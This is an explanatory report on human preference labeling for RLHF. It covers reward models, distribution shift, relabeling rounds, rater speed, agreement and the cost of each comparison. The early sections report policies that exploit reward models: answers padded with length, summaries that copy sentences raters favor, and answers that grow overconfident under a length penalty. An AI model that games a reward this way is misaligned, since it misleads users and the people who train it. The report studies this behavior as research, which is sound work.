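# Cost, speed and volume of human preference labeling, and whether relabeling can keep up with a changing AI model

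## Why a reward model needs new human labels as the policy changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it mostly for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as whether an explanation is clear or a tone is kind. It is one of several stages that follow a language model's general training on large amounts of text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

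In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that turns a situation into an action. Here the policy is the language model being trained, the situation is a prompt, and the action is an answer. The model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so it can answer the same prompt differently on different tries, and people can choose between those answers.

A comparison, or preference label, is one person's judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. A person paid to make these judgments is called a rater. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives a real example. Someone asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and are worth checking. The person preferred the second answer.

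Developers ask people to choose between answers because choices are easier to collect than written answers or scores. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book that people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Asking for a mark out of ten works less well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early experiments at OpenAI, people struggled to give consistent numbers to single answers, while tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as numbers.

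### From comparisons to a score

Raters cannot read everything a policy writes during training. Ziegler and colleagues scored two million answers in each training run but had at most 60,000 human labels per run. So a reward model scores the answers instead. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, and it takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers train it on human comparisons of answers so that the answers people preferred get higher numbers than the ones they rejected.

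The link between numbers and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer scores 2 and the Zuma answer scores 1. From the difference of 1, the formula gives a probability of about 73% that a rater picks Ramaphosa. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. Training changes the reward model's parameters to make the raters' choices more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the rater picks Ramaphosa and 1.31 if the rater picks Zuma. Training on a Zuma choice pushes the two scores closer together.

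Reinforcement learning then trains the policy against the reward model by repeatedly sampling answers from the policy, scoring them, and making high-scoring answers more likely. This can push the policy toward odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. A setting usually written β controls the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1, so small errors in the score can greatly change what the policy writes.

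### How the score goes out of date

Suppose early raters see answers of 50 to 150 words and tend to like detail, so they choose a 150-word answer over a 50-word one 73% of the time. A reward model could fit these choices perfectly with a crude rule that gives one point for every 100 words. Training then makes the policy wordier, because wordier answers score higher, and after a while it writes answers of 200 and 400 words. The rule predicts that a rater will prefer the 400-word answer to the 200-word one 88% of the time. That prediction may be badly wrong, because no rater has seen an answer that long.

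Distribution shift is the gap between the answers the reward model learned from and the answers the policy now gives. Training causes this gap because it is meant to change the policy's answers.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy against a reward model built from 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments). When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in score remained. The human labels favored longer answers only slightly, but the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length (0.72).

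It is harder to tell whether the longer answers were worse. Language models standing in for human judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the original ones 58% of the time, but they also preferred answers from a policy trained only on length 56% of the time, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may themselves favor length. Some of the preference for length may be justified, because people often rate thorough, well-supported answers above vague ones and thorough answers tend to be longer, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges. Reward models also differ in the direction of their error. In a test on school mathematics problems in *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model picked the correct answer over a wrong one 84% of the time when the correct answer was wordy and 50% when it was concise. A newer one from AllenAI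 did so 56% of the time when the correct answer was wordy and 81% when it was concise.

Collecting more comparisons of the original kind would be cheaper than labeling the current policy's answers, but it is not enough. In the example, ten thousand further judgments on answers of 50 to 150 words would only confirm the rule of one point per 100 words. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that the reward model that best fits the starting policy's answers is not, in general, the one that best fits the current policy's answers, even with unlimited labels on the former. This assumes that the reward model cannot reproduce human judgment exactly, which seems safe.

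The other fix is to identify the bad habit and subtract it from the score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by penalizing a small language model for every token. Its answers got shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident in tone and less accurate on open factual questions, while multiple-choice results held steady. Neither side effect appeared in runs without the penalty. The paper also proves that scores computed on a fixed set of old answers cannot distinguish a real repair from a bias that has moved elsewhere. Telling the two apart requires evidence from the newly trained policy's answers, so those answers have to be judged, though not necessarily by humans.

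### One round of relabeling

The direct remedy is relabeling, which here means collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers. Asking raters to judge the old answers again does not help with this problem. Each cycle of relabeling is called a round and has four steps.

1. The developers draw a set of prompts and sample two or more answers to each from the current policy. In the example, these answers now run to 200 and 400 words.
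2. Raters choose between them. Ziegler and colleagues showed four answers at a time, so that a rater had to read the prompt only once. Say that raters choose the 400-word answer over the 200-word one just 40% of the time.
3. The developers update the reward model, typically on all the labels collected so far. To match a 40% preference, the 400-word answer must now score about 0.4 points below the 200-word one, where the old rule put it 2 points above. The early labels stay useful, because they still show that 50 words was too short.
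4. The developers train the policy against the updated reward model. Answers settle at a more moderate length, or change in some other way that the new score favors, and the next round begins.

A round of labeling corrects the reward model only where the sampled answers differ. If the policy now writes only long answers, raters never compare a long answer with a short one, so they can't show that they would have preferred the short one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this among the difficulties of training the two models together, since errors in the reward model become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied answers.

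Relabeling also does not correct the raters' shortcuts. Ziegler and colleagues collected fresh labels throughout their work on summaries, but the resulting policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people, probably because copied sentences are usually true and quick to check. More labels from the same raters, given the same instructions, would probably have rewarded more copying.

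Ackermann and colleagues propose a way to adjust for distribution shift without new labels, because they consider new human comparisons "both costly and time-consuming". They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons but give more weight to pairs of answers that the current policy is more likely to produce than the original policy was. If the current policy is three times as likely as the original to write each answer in a pair, that pair gets nine times the weight. The method improved results on a summarization task and a chatbot task. However, their guarantee on its accuracy weakens as the policy moves further from its starting point and the largest weights grow, and reweighting cannot provide human judgments on kinds of answers that no rater has seen.

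### Once, in rounds, or continuously

Developers who collect human labels have to decide when to collect them. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compares the options.

In one-off labeling, called "offline" in the literature, raters judge answers from the starting policy. The developers fit the reward model to these judgments once and keep it fixed while the policy trains. This arrangement is the simplest and the most exposed to distribution shift.

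In periodic relabeling, developers run a series of rounds like the one above. Asghari and colleagues used rounds of 400 batches with 64 prompts each, or 25,600 comparisons a round. They reported better results with shorter rounds, but they retrained both models from the start each round, so shorter rounds required more computation. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collecting labels too often wastes information in them, and collecting them too rarely lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable.

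In continuous ("online") relabeling, the reward model and the policy change in small steps as labels come in. Asghari and colleagues updated both after every 64 comparisons. Their most developed version also chose which answers to show a rater. The policy wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, and a hundred small variants of the reward model's scoring layer each estimated the probability that a rater would prefer one answer to the other in each of the 120 possible pairs. The program then selected the pair on which those estimates varied most. For a prompt asking whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative, the least useful pair was "Positive." against "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and the most useful was "positive" against "Neutral", which disagree. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues,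 2026) uses uncertainty in a related way, as a bonus that steers the policy toward kinds of answer that past labels cover poorly.

How much the timing of labeling matters seems to depend on the task. Ziegler and colleagues compared one-off and continuous labeling using equal numbers of real human labels. When the task was to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, with 5,000 labels, raters showed almost no preference between the resulting policies (50% to 50% and 48% to 52%). When the task was to summarize Reddit posts, with 60,000 labels, raters preferred the continuously labeled policy 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, or 64% according to its results table. Either figure shows a clear preference, but it comes from few training runs, and the researchers caution that results vary considerably from run to run.

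They nonetheless advised against fully continuous labeling. The software was complicated, and a fault in any part stopped the whole process. Quality control was also harder, because some of a poor rater's labels could already have gone into the reward model by the time they identified the rater. They planned to collect labels in batches in future.

### Two rates

Whether relabeling can keep up with a changing policy depends on two rates. The first is how fast new comparisons are needed, which depends on how quickly the policy's answers move away from those already judged and how many labels it takes to correct the reward model each time. The second is throughput, the rate at which people deliver usable comparisons, which depends on how long a rater spends on each one, what it costs, and how many suitable raters are available.

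Turnaround, the time between sampling an answer and using its label in training, matters separately from throughput. A developer can double throughput by hiring twice as many raters, but a label that arrives after the policy has changed describes answers that the policy may no longer give. Asghari and colleagues did not have this problem because they simulated their raters with a large reward model, which returned choices at once. Ziegler and colleagues used human raters, and their program kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with them at all times. It paused the policy's training whenever labels fell behind schedule, so training could go only as fast as people could judge. The question is whether human labels can arrive quickly enough, and in large enough numbers, to keep the reward model accurate without slowing the policy's training.

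## How long a rater takes over one comparison

Researchers usually report the time for one comparison as active judging time, which runs from when a rater opens a pair of answers to when they choose one. Paid time is longer because it also covers breaks, training, questions about the instructions and quality checks.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes this extra work at OpenAI. The researchers paid raters by the hour, trained them before the main work began, answered their questions in a shared chat room and held occasional video calls about disagreements. Between 10 and 20% of each rater's tasks came from a shared pool used to check quality.

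If judging takes 57 seconds, 15% of a rater's comparisons serve only as checks, and the rater judges for 45 minutes of each paid hour, the employer gets about 40 new comparisons per paid hour. It would get 63 if the whole hour went to new comparisons. Each new comparison therefore takes about 89 seconds of paid time.

### Measured times

Simple judgments take seconds. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that eight people judging how well captions fit images took about ten seconds per judgment, including reading.

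Choosing between two chatbot replies takes about a minute. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) timed 32 professional raters who read conversations of three to five turns and chose the better of two replies, or neither. They took an average of 57.4 seconds to judge helpfulness and 56.2 seconds to judge harmlessness, across 2,100 judgments of each kind. The medians were about ten seconds lower. These times exclude pauses longer than 30 seconds, so they may omit some reading as well as breaks.

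Longer texts take several minutes. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories of roughly 500 words each, answering six questions about each pair. The median time per pair was 108 seconds for the fastest student and 418 seconds for the slowest.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had each rater read a document, a deliberately difficult question about it and two long answers. Just choosing between the answers took 419 seconds on average, after the researchers dropped extreme times.

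Comparing professional work takes longer still. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, experienced professionals ranked documents, spreadsheets and other work products. Each comparison took over an hour on average. An expert grading a given task for the first time took 109 minutes, probably because they first had to study the request and its attached files.

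| What raters compared | Source | Time per comparison | Comparisons per hour of judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* | about 10 seconds | about 360 |
| Chatbot replies | He and colleagues | about 57 seconds | about 63 |
| 500-word stories | *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | 108 to 418 seconds | 9 to 33 |
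| Long answers about a document | CH-Wang and colleagues | 419 seconds | about 9 |
| Professional work products | Patwardhan and colleagues | over an hour | less than 1 |

For the OpenAI summaries, Stiennon and colleagues report only that the training set took "thousands of labeler hours". They released 64,832 comparisons, so 2,000 hours would mean just under two minutes per comparison and 5,000 hours about four and a half. The summaries were under 48 tokens long, but raters had to write down what each one seemed to mean and then read the original post.

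### Why the times differ so much

The length of the answers sets a minimum time for a rater who reads everything. *Howzat?* (2024), a study in which educators compared programming hints for beginners, cites an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction. At that speed, a rater needs a little over four minutes to read two 500-word answers. Reading the prompt, doing any checking and choosing between the answers take more time.

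Many raters work faster than normal reading speed allows, which suggests that they skim. The student who took 108 seconds over two 500-word stories would have had to read more than 550 words a minute to read both in full. *Howzat?* found that judging time rose with the number of words, but concluded that participants probably did not read most hints in full. The 57 seconds reported by He and colleagues would cover about 230 words at normal speed, so either the conversations were short or the raters skipped parts of them.

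Harder comparisons take longer because the rater has to understand the task before judging the answers. In GDPval, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes, more than a quarter as long, to review an attempt at it.

Checking facts can take longer than the rest of a comparison. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors took a median of about 50 minutes per example to review code written by ChatGPT and write critiques of it. They could run the code and look things up in manuals, but they still missed many bugs, partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries involved. The figure indicates how long a careful check of one answer can take, though it isn't the time for a comparison, because writing a critique is more work than choosing between two answers.

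Close pairs are also harder to judge. When Stiennon and colleagues judged the same comparisons, they agreed with each other about 80% of the time if one summary came from an early model and the other from a person, but only about 65% of the time if both came from the same trained policy. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, but discussion takes the time of at least two people.

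In relabeling, both answers usually come from the current policy, and some comparisons will end without a preference. In a study by He and colleagues, raters chose "neutral" in 31% of helpfulness judgments and 44% of harmlessness judgments. Discarding these would raise the time per usable comparison from 57 to 83 seconds for helpfulness and from 56 to 100 seconds for harmlessness. Developers can instead keep neutral judgments and train the reward model to score the two answers equally, but such a label does not show which answer the policy should move toward.

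In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing lawyers took less than half as long to choose the better of two AI-written legal documents as to score one against a list of criteria. Comparison is therefore already one of the quicker ways to collect a judgment.

### How often raters agree

Fast labeling is of little use if the labels are unreliable, and raters often disagree. In Stiennon and colleagues' training data, two raters who saw the same pair of summaries agreed 72% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues' experts agreed 71% of the time. CH-Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.47, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. That corresponds to about 73% agreement if raters chose each side equally often. The agreement rates are almost the same even though the tasks differ greatly in length and difficulty.

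Agreement can be much lower when raters' tastes differ. Among the seven students who compared stories, agreement was 0.07 on a similar scale. One student preferred the stories written by models trained for step-by-step reasoning 80% of the time, and another only 37%. The paper attributes the low agreement to differences in what the students valued in a story, not to careless work.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so small a sample, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, but the result suggests that some disagreement between raters arises because individual raters are inconsistent.

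Agreement and accuracy are different numbers. Suppose that one answer really is better and that each rater independently picks it with probability $p$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Raters who are each right about 83% of the time would agree with each other 72% of the time, while raters who are each right 70% of the time would agree only 58% of the time. Raters who share a mistaken habit will agree more often than their accuracy would predict.

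Asking several people to judge the same pair and taking the majority removes some random error. If each vote is independently right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five is right 84% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues measured a smaller gain. Taking the majority of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Part of the reason is that the researchers also made mistakes, since they agreed with each other only 73% of the time on the pairs they checked most. Under the simple model above, if three raters were each right 83% of the time, their majority would be right 92% of the time but would match a researcher only about 79% of the time.

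Yang and colleagues could test accuracy more directly because they had an AI model write each legal document at three intended levels of quality. About 67% of individual comparisons favored the document meant to be better. Combining the roughly 50 comparisons collected for each task put the three versions in nearly the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.91.

Voting worked well there because the errors were mostly random. It would not have helped Ziegler and colleagues, whose raters shared a preference for summaries that copied sentences from the source.

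### A second vote or a new pair

A developer with a fixed number of rater hours has to choose between collecting more votes per pair and labeling more pairs. For training a reward model, labeling new pairs is usually the better use of the time.

In the standard theory of learning from randomly mislabeled examples, the number of examples needed is proportional to $1/(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that a label is right. If 1,000 pairs with one vote each are enough when votes are right 70% of the time, the developer would need only about 500 pairs with a majority of three, but 1,500 votes in total. With a majority of five, the developer would need about 350 pairs and 1,760 votes. This calculation ignores that new pairs also expose the reward model to more kinds of answer.

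The developer can save some votes by asking for a third only when the first two disagree. This gives the same result as always collecting three and taking the majority, and it takes an average of 2.4 votes per pair when each vote is right 70% of the time. The total is still about 1,200 votes, compared with 1,000 for single votes.

OpenAI's experience fits the theory. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to maximize throughput. They also found that labels from less confident raters were worth keeping and that excluding raters with lower agreement did not help the reward model.

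Extra votes are worth more in a few situations:

- Good prompts may be scarce. Patwardhan and colleagues had 220 tasks in the part of GDPval that they graded, each built by a professional, so they had three experts grade each model answer. This seldom applies to ordinary relabeling, because the policy can write new answers cheaply.
- The labels may serve to test the reward model instead of training it. A wrong label in a test set makes a good reward model look worse than it is, and a small test set has few other labels to dilute the mistake.
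- The developer may want to know which raters need help, which requires several people to judge the same pairs.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many more labels close pairs need. By the equation for agreement, $(2p-1)^2$ equals $2A-1$. For the researchers' own judgments of summaries, this is 0.6 at 80% agreement and 0.3 at 65%. By this estimate, a developer needs about twice as many labels when both answers come from the same trained policy as when an early model's answer is compared with a person's. The real ratio depends on what the reward model has to learn from each pair.

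### Cutting the time allowed

Clients can raise throughput by giving raters less time or by keeping only the fast ones. Stiennon and colleagues kept raters who passed a minimum standard for both speed and agreement with the researchers. The effect of a tighter time limit on the labels is much less well documented than how long judging takes, so any estimate of it has to rely on what is known about reading speed and error.

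Suppose a client cuts the time limit for comparing two 500-word answers from five minutes to two. At 240 words a minute, a rater can now read at most 480 of the 1,000 words. Raters can complete 2.5 times as many comparisons per hour, but if accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the formula implies that the developer needs 2.25 times as many labels, which cancels almost all of the gain. If accuracy falls to 65%, the developer needs four times as many labels and ends up worse off.

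Rushed raters may also err in the same direction, and collecting more labels will not correct that. A rater who has no time to check a claim can still see which answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Yang and colleagues warn that raters can agree because they rely on the same surface features. In the *Howzat?* study, educators who probably skimmed most of the hints still showed good agreement. A developer who monitored only agreement might therefore see no change after shortening the time limit, while the reward model learned to favor answers that look good at a glance.

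Asking raters for more information while they are already reading may be more productive than asking afterward. CH-Wang and colleagues had raters mark passages they liked or disliked and tick reasons for each, in addition to choosing an answer. The average time rose 9%, from 419 to 455 seconds. In a study by He and colleagues, raters watched a replay of their own work afterward and explained each choice aloud, which took about five times as long as the judgment.

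CH-Wang and colleagues then had the model rewrite the passages raters disliked, and trained it to prefer each rewrite to the version before it. Four human judges preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained on the plain choices. The test used only 263 comparisons among seven versions of a small model, and the estimated advantage ranged from very small to large.

### Help from AI models

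A developer can also give the rater an AI model's criticism of the answers. McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 to point out errors in code and gave its comments to some contractors as a first draft of their own critiques. These contractors often kept or deleted the model's comments, and less often added new ones. Their critiques were more complete than those of contractors working alone and contained fewer invented problems than the model's.

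The researchers also tried the critic on ordinary chatbot answers. They took training examples that one rater had called flawless and, where the critic claimed to find a problem, showed a person both the answer and the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second rater judged "flawless" answers without any criticism, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the critic had selected the cases in the first group, but the result suggests that raters miss errors they would recognize if someone pointed them out.

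This is evidence that AI help improves judgments, but not that it makes them faster. A rater has to read the criticism and decide whether it is true. At 240 words a minute, reading a 120-word criticism takes half a minute, which is negligible in a 50-minute code review but adds about 50% to a 57-second comparison. Help probably saves time mainly when it points the rater to an error that would otherwise take a long time to find.

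The critic can also introduce errors. It sometimes described bugs that did not exist, and a rater who trusted it would mark down a good answer. McAleese and colleagues did not train a coding policy on the assisted judgments to see whether it improved, and they warn that a critic could replace some human biases with new ones. If every rater uses the same critic, its mistakes will appear in all of their labels, and a majority vote will not remove them.

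## What one comparison costs, from crowdworkers to specialists

The rater's pay for judging is only part of what a comparison costs. The buyer, usually the AI developer, also pays for extra votes, for someone to check the work, for the vendor that recruits and manages the raters, and for labels that turn out to be unusable. The full price is

$$\text{price per usable label} = \frac{(\text{pay per hour} \times \text{hours per judgment} \times \text{votes per item}) + \text{review} + \text{vendor's margin}}{\text{share of labels accepted}}$$

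If a rater earns $31 an hour, about the average for AI training work, and each pair gets one vote, the 57-second choice between two chatbot replies costs 49 cents in judging time. With the breaks and quality checks assumed in the previous section, each new comparison takes about 89 seconds of paid time, which costs 77 cents. A vendor that keeps 35% of what the buyer pays adds 41 cents, bringing the price to $1.18. If the developer discards the 31% of judgments that come back neutral, each usable label costs $1.71 ($1.18 divided by 0.69), about three and a half times the cost of the judging alone.

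The cost of a usable label is the cost of collecting one label divided by the share of labels accepted. Discarding half the labels therefore doubles the cost of each usable one, whether the rater is a student or a surgeon.

### What the rater earns and what the buyer pays

Job advertisements list the rater's pay, while research papers usually report what the buyer spent. The difference depends on how much work the intermediary does.

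Crowdwork platforms mostly supply workers and a payment system for a modest fee. For *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020), a study of how to rank search results, researchers paid workers $2.00 for every ten comparisons and paid Amazon, which ran the platform, another $0.40, a sixth of the total. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues paid £234 to their raters and £77.92, a quarter of the total, to Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants.

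Vendors that recruit specialists and organize their work keep a larger share. Mercor, one of the best-known, finds doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals for AI developers. On its first deal, a client paid $500 a week for a software developer, and Mercor passed roughly 70% of that to the developer, according to Fortune (2025). That deal was ordinary recruiting, but the share seems to have stayed similar since Mercor moved into AI training. Sacra, an investment research site, estimates that Mercor pays contractors 60 to 70% of its gross revenue. On that estimate, a buyer pays $1.43 to $1.67 for every dollar a rater receives, so a specialist who earns $111 an hour costs the buyer $159 to $185.

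Raters may also receive less than the advertised rate. Dagens PS, a Swedish business news site, describes complaints about unpaid tests. It also cites a Fast Company report about a worker who lost $3,000 of pay when a platform closed their account over alleged cheating, which the worker denies. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found a company promising €26 an hour to people who label data in Swedish, while workers on LinkedIn reported earning as little as €3. These are individual complaints, so they are weak evidence of typical pay.

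Someone has to bear the cost of rejected work. If a platform refuses to pay for it, the buyer's price looks lower because the rater absorbed the loss. The researchers who studied search results took the loss themselves by paying workers who failed a check question, though they discarded those workers' judgments and barred them from further tasks. They spent $3,879.60 on 15,349 comparisons, or just over 25 cents each, when the listed price with Amazon's fee was 24 cents. The extra cent probably covers the discarded work and some pilot judgments.

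### What buyers have paid

The lowest recent price is for labeling very short texts. Hakimi and colleagues had raters read German TikTok comments, with a median length of 14 words, and answer two yes-or-no questions about whether each one was hostile to immigrants. Labeling 5,000 comments cost $416, or 8.3 cents each.

That average mixes comments with different numbers of votes. Six people judged each of 250 comments, three judged each of another 950, and one judged each of the remaining 3,800. The 8,150 votes cost about five cents each and took eleven or twelve seconds of paid time each. This price is a lower bound for human labeling in general. A comparison would cost more, because the rater has to read a prompt and two answers.

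Votes cost more in a second study of short texts, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis (2026)*, where crowdworkers marked which features of a product or service a text praised or criticized. Each example cost £0.41, including three votes and platform fees, or about 14 pence (18 US cents) per vote.

The 25 cents for search results is a better guide to the cost of reward model data, because those workers chose between two texts. The researchers expected at least one choice a minute, which implies pay of about $12 an hour. At $31 an hour, a one-minute choice would cost 52 cents in pay alone.

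*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023), which compares human labels with labels from a language model, assumes a higher price of $0.67 per human label. This is based on a rate of $0.11 per 50 words and 304 words per label. Reading 304 words takes about 77 seconds at a normal speed of 238 words a minute, so the assumed price is equivalent to about $31 an hour. The estimate leaves out the cost of training raters and hiring experts. Because it charges by the word, it also assigns the same price to a claim that takes ten minutes to check as to an equally long one that the rater can accept at a glance.

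The highest of these estimates is also the least direct. To compare human and AI-made training data at equal cost, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, took the price of human data from a 2022 project by Ganguli and colleagues. That project paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 to try to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. Dividing $60,000 by the 45,000 samples in the released dataset gives about $1.30 per sample, the figure Banerjee and colleagues used. Dividing it by the 39,000 samples that Ganguli and colleagues reported gives about $1.55.

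This is a rough guide to the price of a comparison. It may be too high for short comparisons, because the workers also had to write provocations. It may also be too low, because it covers only the workers' earnings and rests on a bill of "at least" $60,000. If a vendor kept 35% of the buyer's payment, $1.30 of labor would cost the buyer $2.00. Banerjee and colleagues describe their figure as what someone would plausibly pay to commission similar data, and they tested how much their results depended on it. They don't claim that the datasets they trained on cost that much, and one of those datasets came from existing Reddit data.

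| Source | What the rater did | Price | What the price includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hakimi and colleagues | classified a 14-word comment | $0.083 per comment | pay and platform fee |
| *Assessing top-k preferences* | compared two search results | $0.25 per comparison | pay, platform fee and discarded work |
| Lee and colleagues | compared two answers (assumed price) | $0.67 per label | a charge per word |
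| Banerjee and colleagues | provoked a chatbot | $1.30 to $1.55 per sample | pay only |

AI developers usually buy labels through contracts, not one at a time. In his lecture, Lambert describes a typical contract as costing about $500,000, with the labels arriving in several batches. The buyer and vendor use the early batches to narrow down the goals and the method, and the buyer throws much of that work away. He adds that larger contracts vary widely, that vendors favor well-known customers with big budgets, and that customers waste some of the millions they spend. Contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data, which helps explain why public prices come mostly from academic studies.

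Lambert does not say how many comparisons $500,000 buys. At the $1.18 worked out above, it would buy about 424,000 short chatbot comparisons. If the buyer discarded a fifth of them, the remaining 339,000 would each have cost $1.48. The early waste comes from settling the instructions, so a developer who relabels regularly can avoid most of it in later rounds if the instructions stay the same.

### The expert premium

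A specialist's comparison usually costs more than a generalist's because the specialist earns more per hour and the comparisons that call for a specialist tend to take longer. These two ratios multiply, so a specialist who earns four times as much and takes five times as long costs twenty times as much per comparison.

Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts average pay for AI trainers of all kinds at $31 an hour in early 2026, based on listings from Glassdoor, ZipRecruiter and Indeed. Entry-level work, which includes ranking chatbot answers, pays $12 to $25. People with professional credentials or long experience get $75 to $200 or more.

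Mercor claims a much higher average for its own contractors. The company's page for experts gives $111 an hour, according to Dagens PS, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fast Company that the average was around $125. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor's website claimed $86. Mercor competes for professionals and has a reason to advertise high pay, so these figures call for some caution. The rise from $86 to $111 may mean that Mercor raised its rates, or only that more of its work went to doctors and other highly paid people. The average also covers work other than comparisons, including writing medical cases, legal questions and mathematics problems hard enough to make a model fail, and then correcting the model's answers.

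Specialist pay of $111 is 3.6 times the $31 average, but that average already includes some specialists, so the gap between specialists and ordinary raters is probably wider. Compared with entry-level pay of $12 to $25, the ratio is between 4 and 9. The advertised ratio is smaller at DataAnnotation, a subsidiary of the labeling company Surge AI, which offers pay from $20 an hour for generalists and from $40 for projects that need a background in law, medicine or finance, according to Built In.

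Pay within one field varies widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median hourly rates that platforms advertised on December 4, 2026:

- In medicine and nursing, medians ranged from $37 at Invisible to $180 at Handshake AI.
- In law, they ranged from $20 at RWS TrainAI Community to $141 at IXO.
- In finance and accounting, they ranged from $18 at Volga Partners to $180 at Surge AI.
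- In software and IT, they ranged from $30 at Rise Data Labs to $110 at IXO.

Part of the difference comes from hiring in different countries. But even among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform advertised about four times as much as the worst-paying one in the typical kind of work. The choice of platform can therefore affect cost as much as hiring a specialist.

Some individual advertisements offer even more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, lists up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint found Mercor offering up to $250 for a dermatologist, $150 for a poet and $45 for a video editor. These are maximum rates, and Mercor's usual range for lawyers is $60 to $150, according to Dagens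 PS. An Italian lawyer told Fast Company that his legal assignments start at around $80.

Specialists take longer mainly because developers give them longer and harder material. A doctor choosing between two short chatbot replies need not be slower than anyone else, and 57 seconds of work at $111 an hour costs $1.76.

*ExpertQA (2023)* recruited 484 people through Prolific who had formal education in their field and at least three years' work in it. It paid them $15 an hour, plus bonuses when the work ran long. They took an average of 13.83 minutes on each question-answer pair, so each pair cost about $3.46 in pay, seven times the 49 cents for a chatbot comparison. The whole difference came from the time each pair took, since the experts earned half as much per hour. Their low rate partly reflects the study's date and its use of Prolific, through which it recruited participants in 26 countries.

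The next table applies the two average rates to judging times from the previous section. It counts labor only, with one vote per comparison.

| Comparison | Judging time | Pay per hour | Labor cost | Comparisons per $10,000 of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chatbot replies, generalist | 57 seconds | $31 | $0.49 | about 20,400 |
| Two long answers about a document, generalist | 419 seconds | $31 | $3.61 | about 2,770 |
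| Two long answers about a document, specialist | 419 seconds | $111 | $12.92 | about 770 |
| Professional work products, specialist | 1 hour | $111 | $111 | about 90 |

The cost of one comparison rises by a factor of 26 from the first row to the third. Longer judging time accounts for a factor of 7.4 and higher pay for 3.6, so the length of the material matters more here than the rater's credentials. If raters can still give a useful judgment from a shorter answer, or from one section of a long one, a developer may save more by shortening the material than by hiring cheaper raters.

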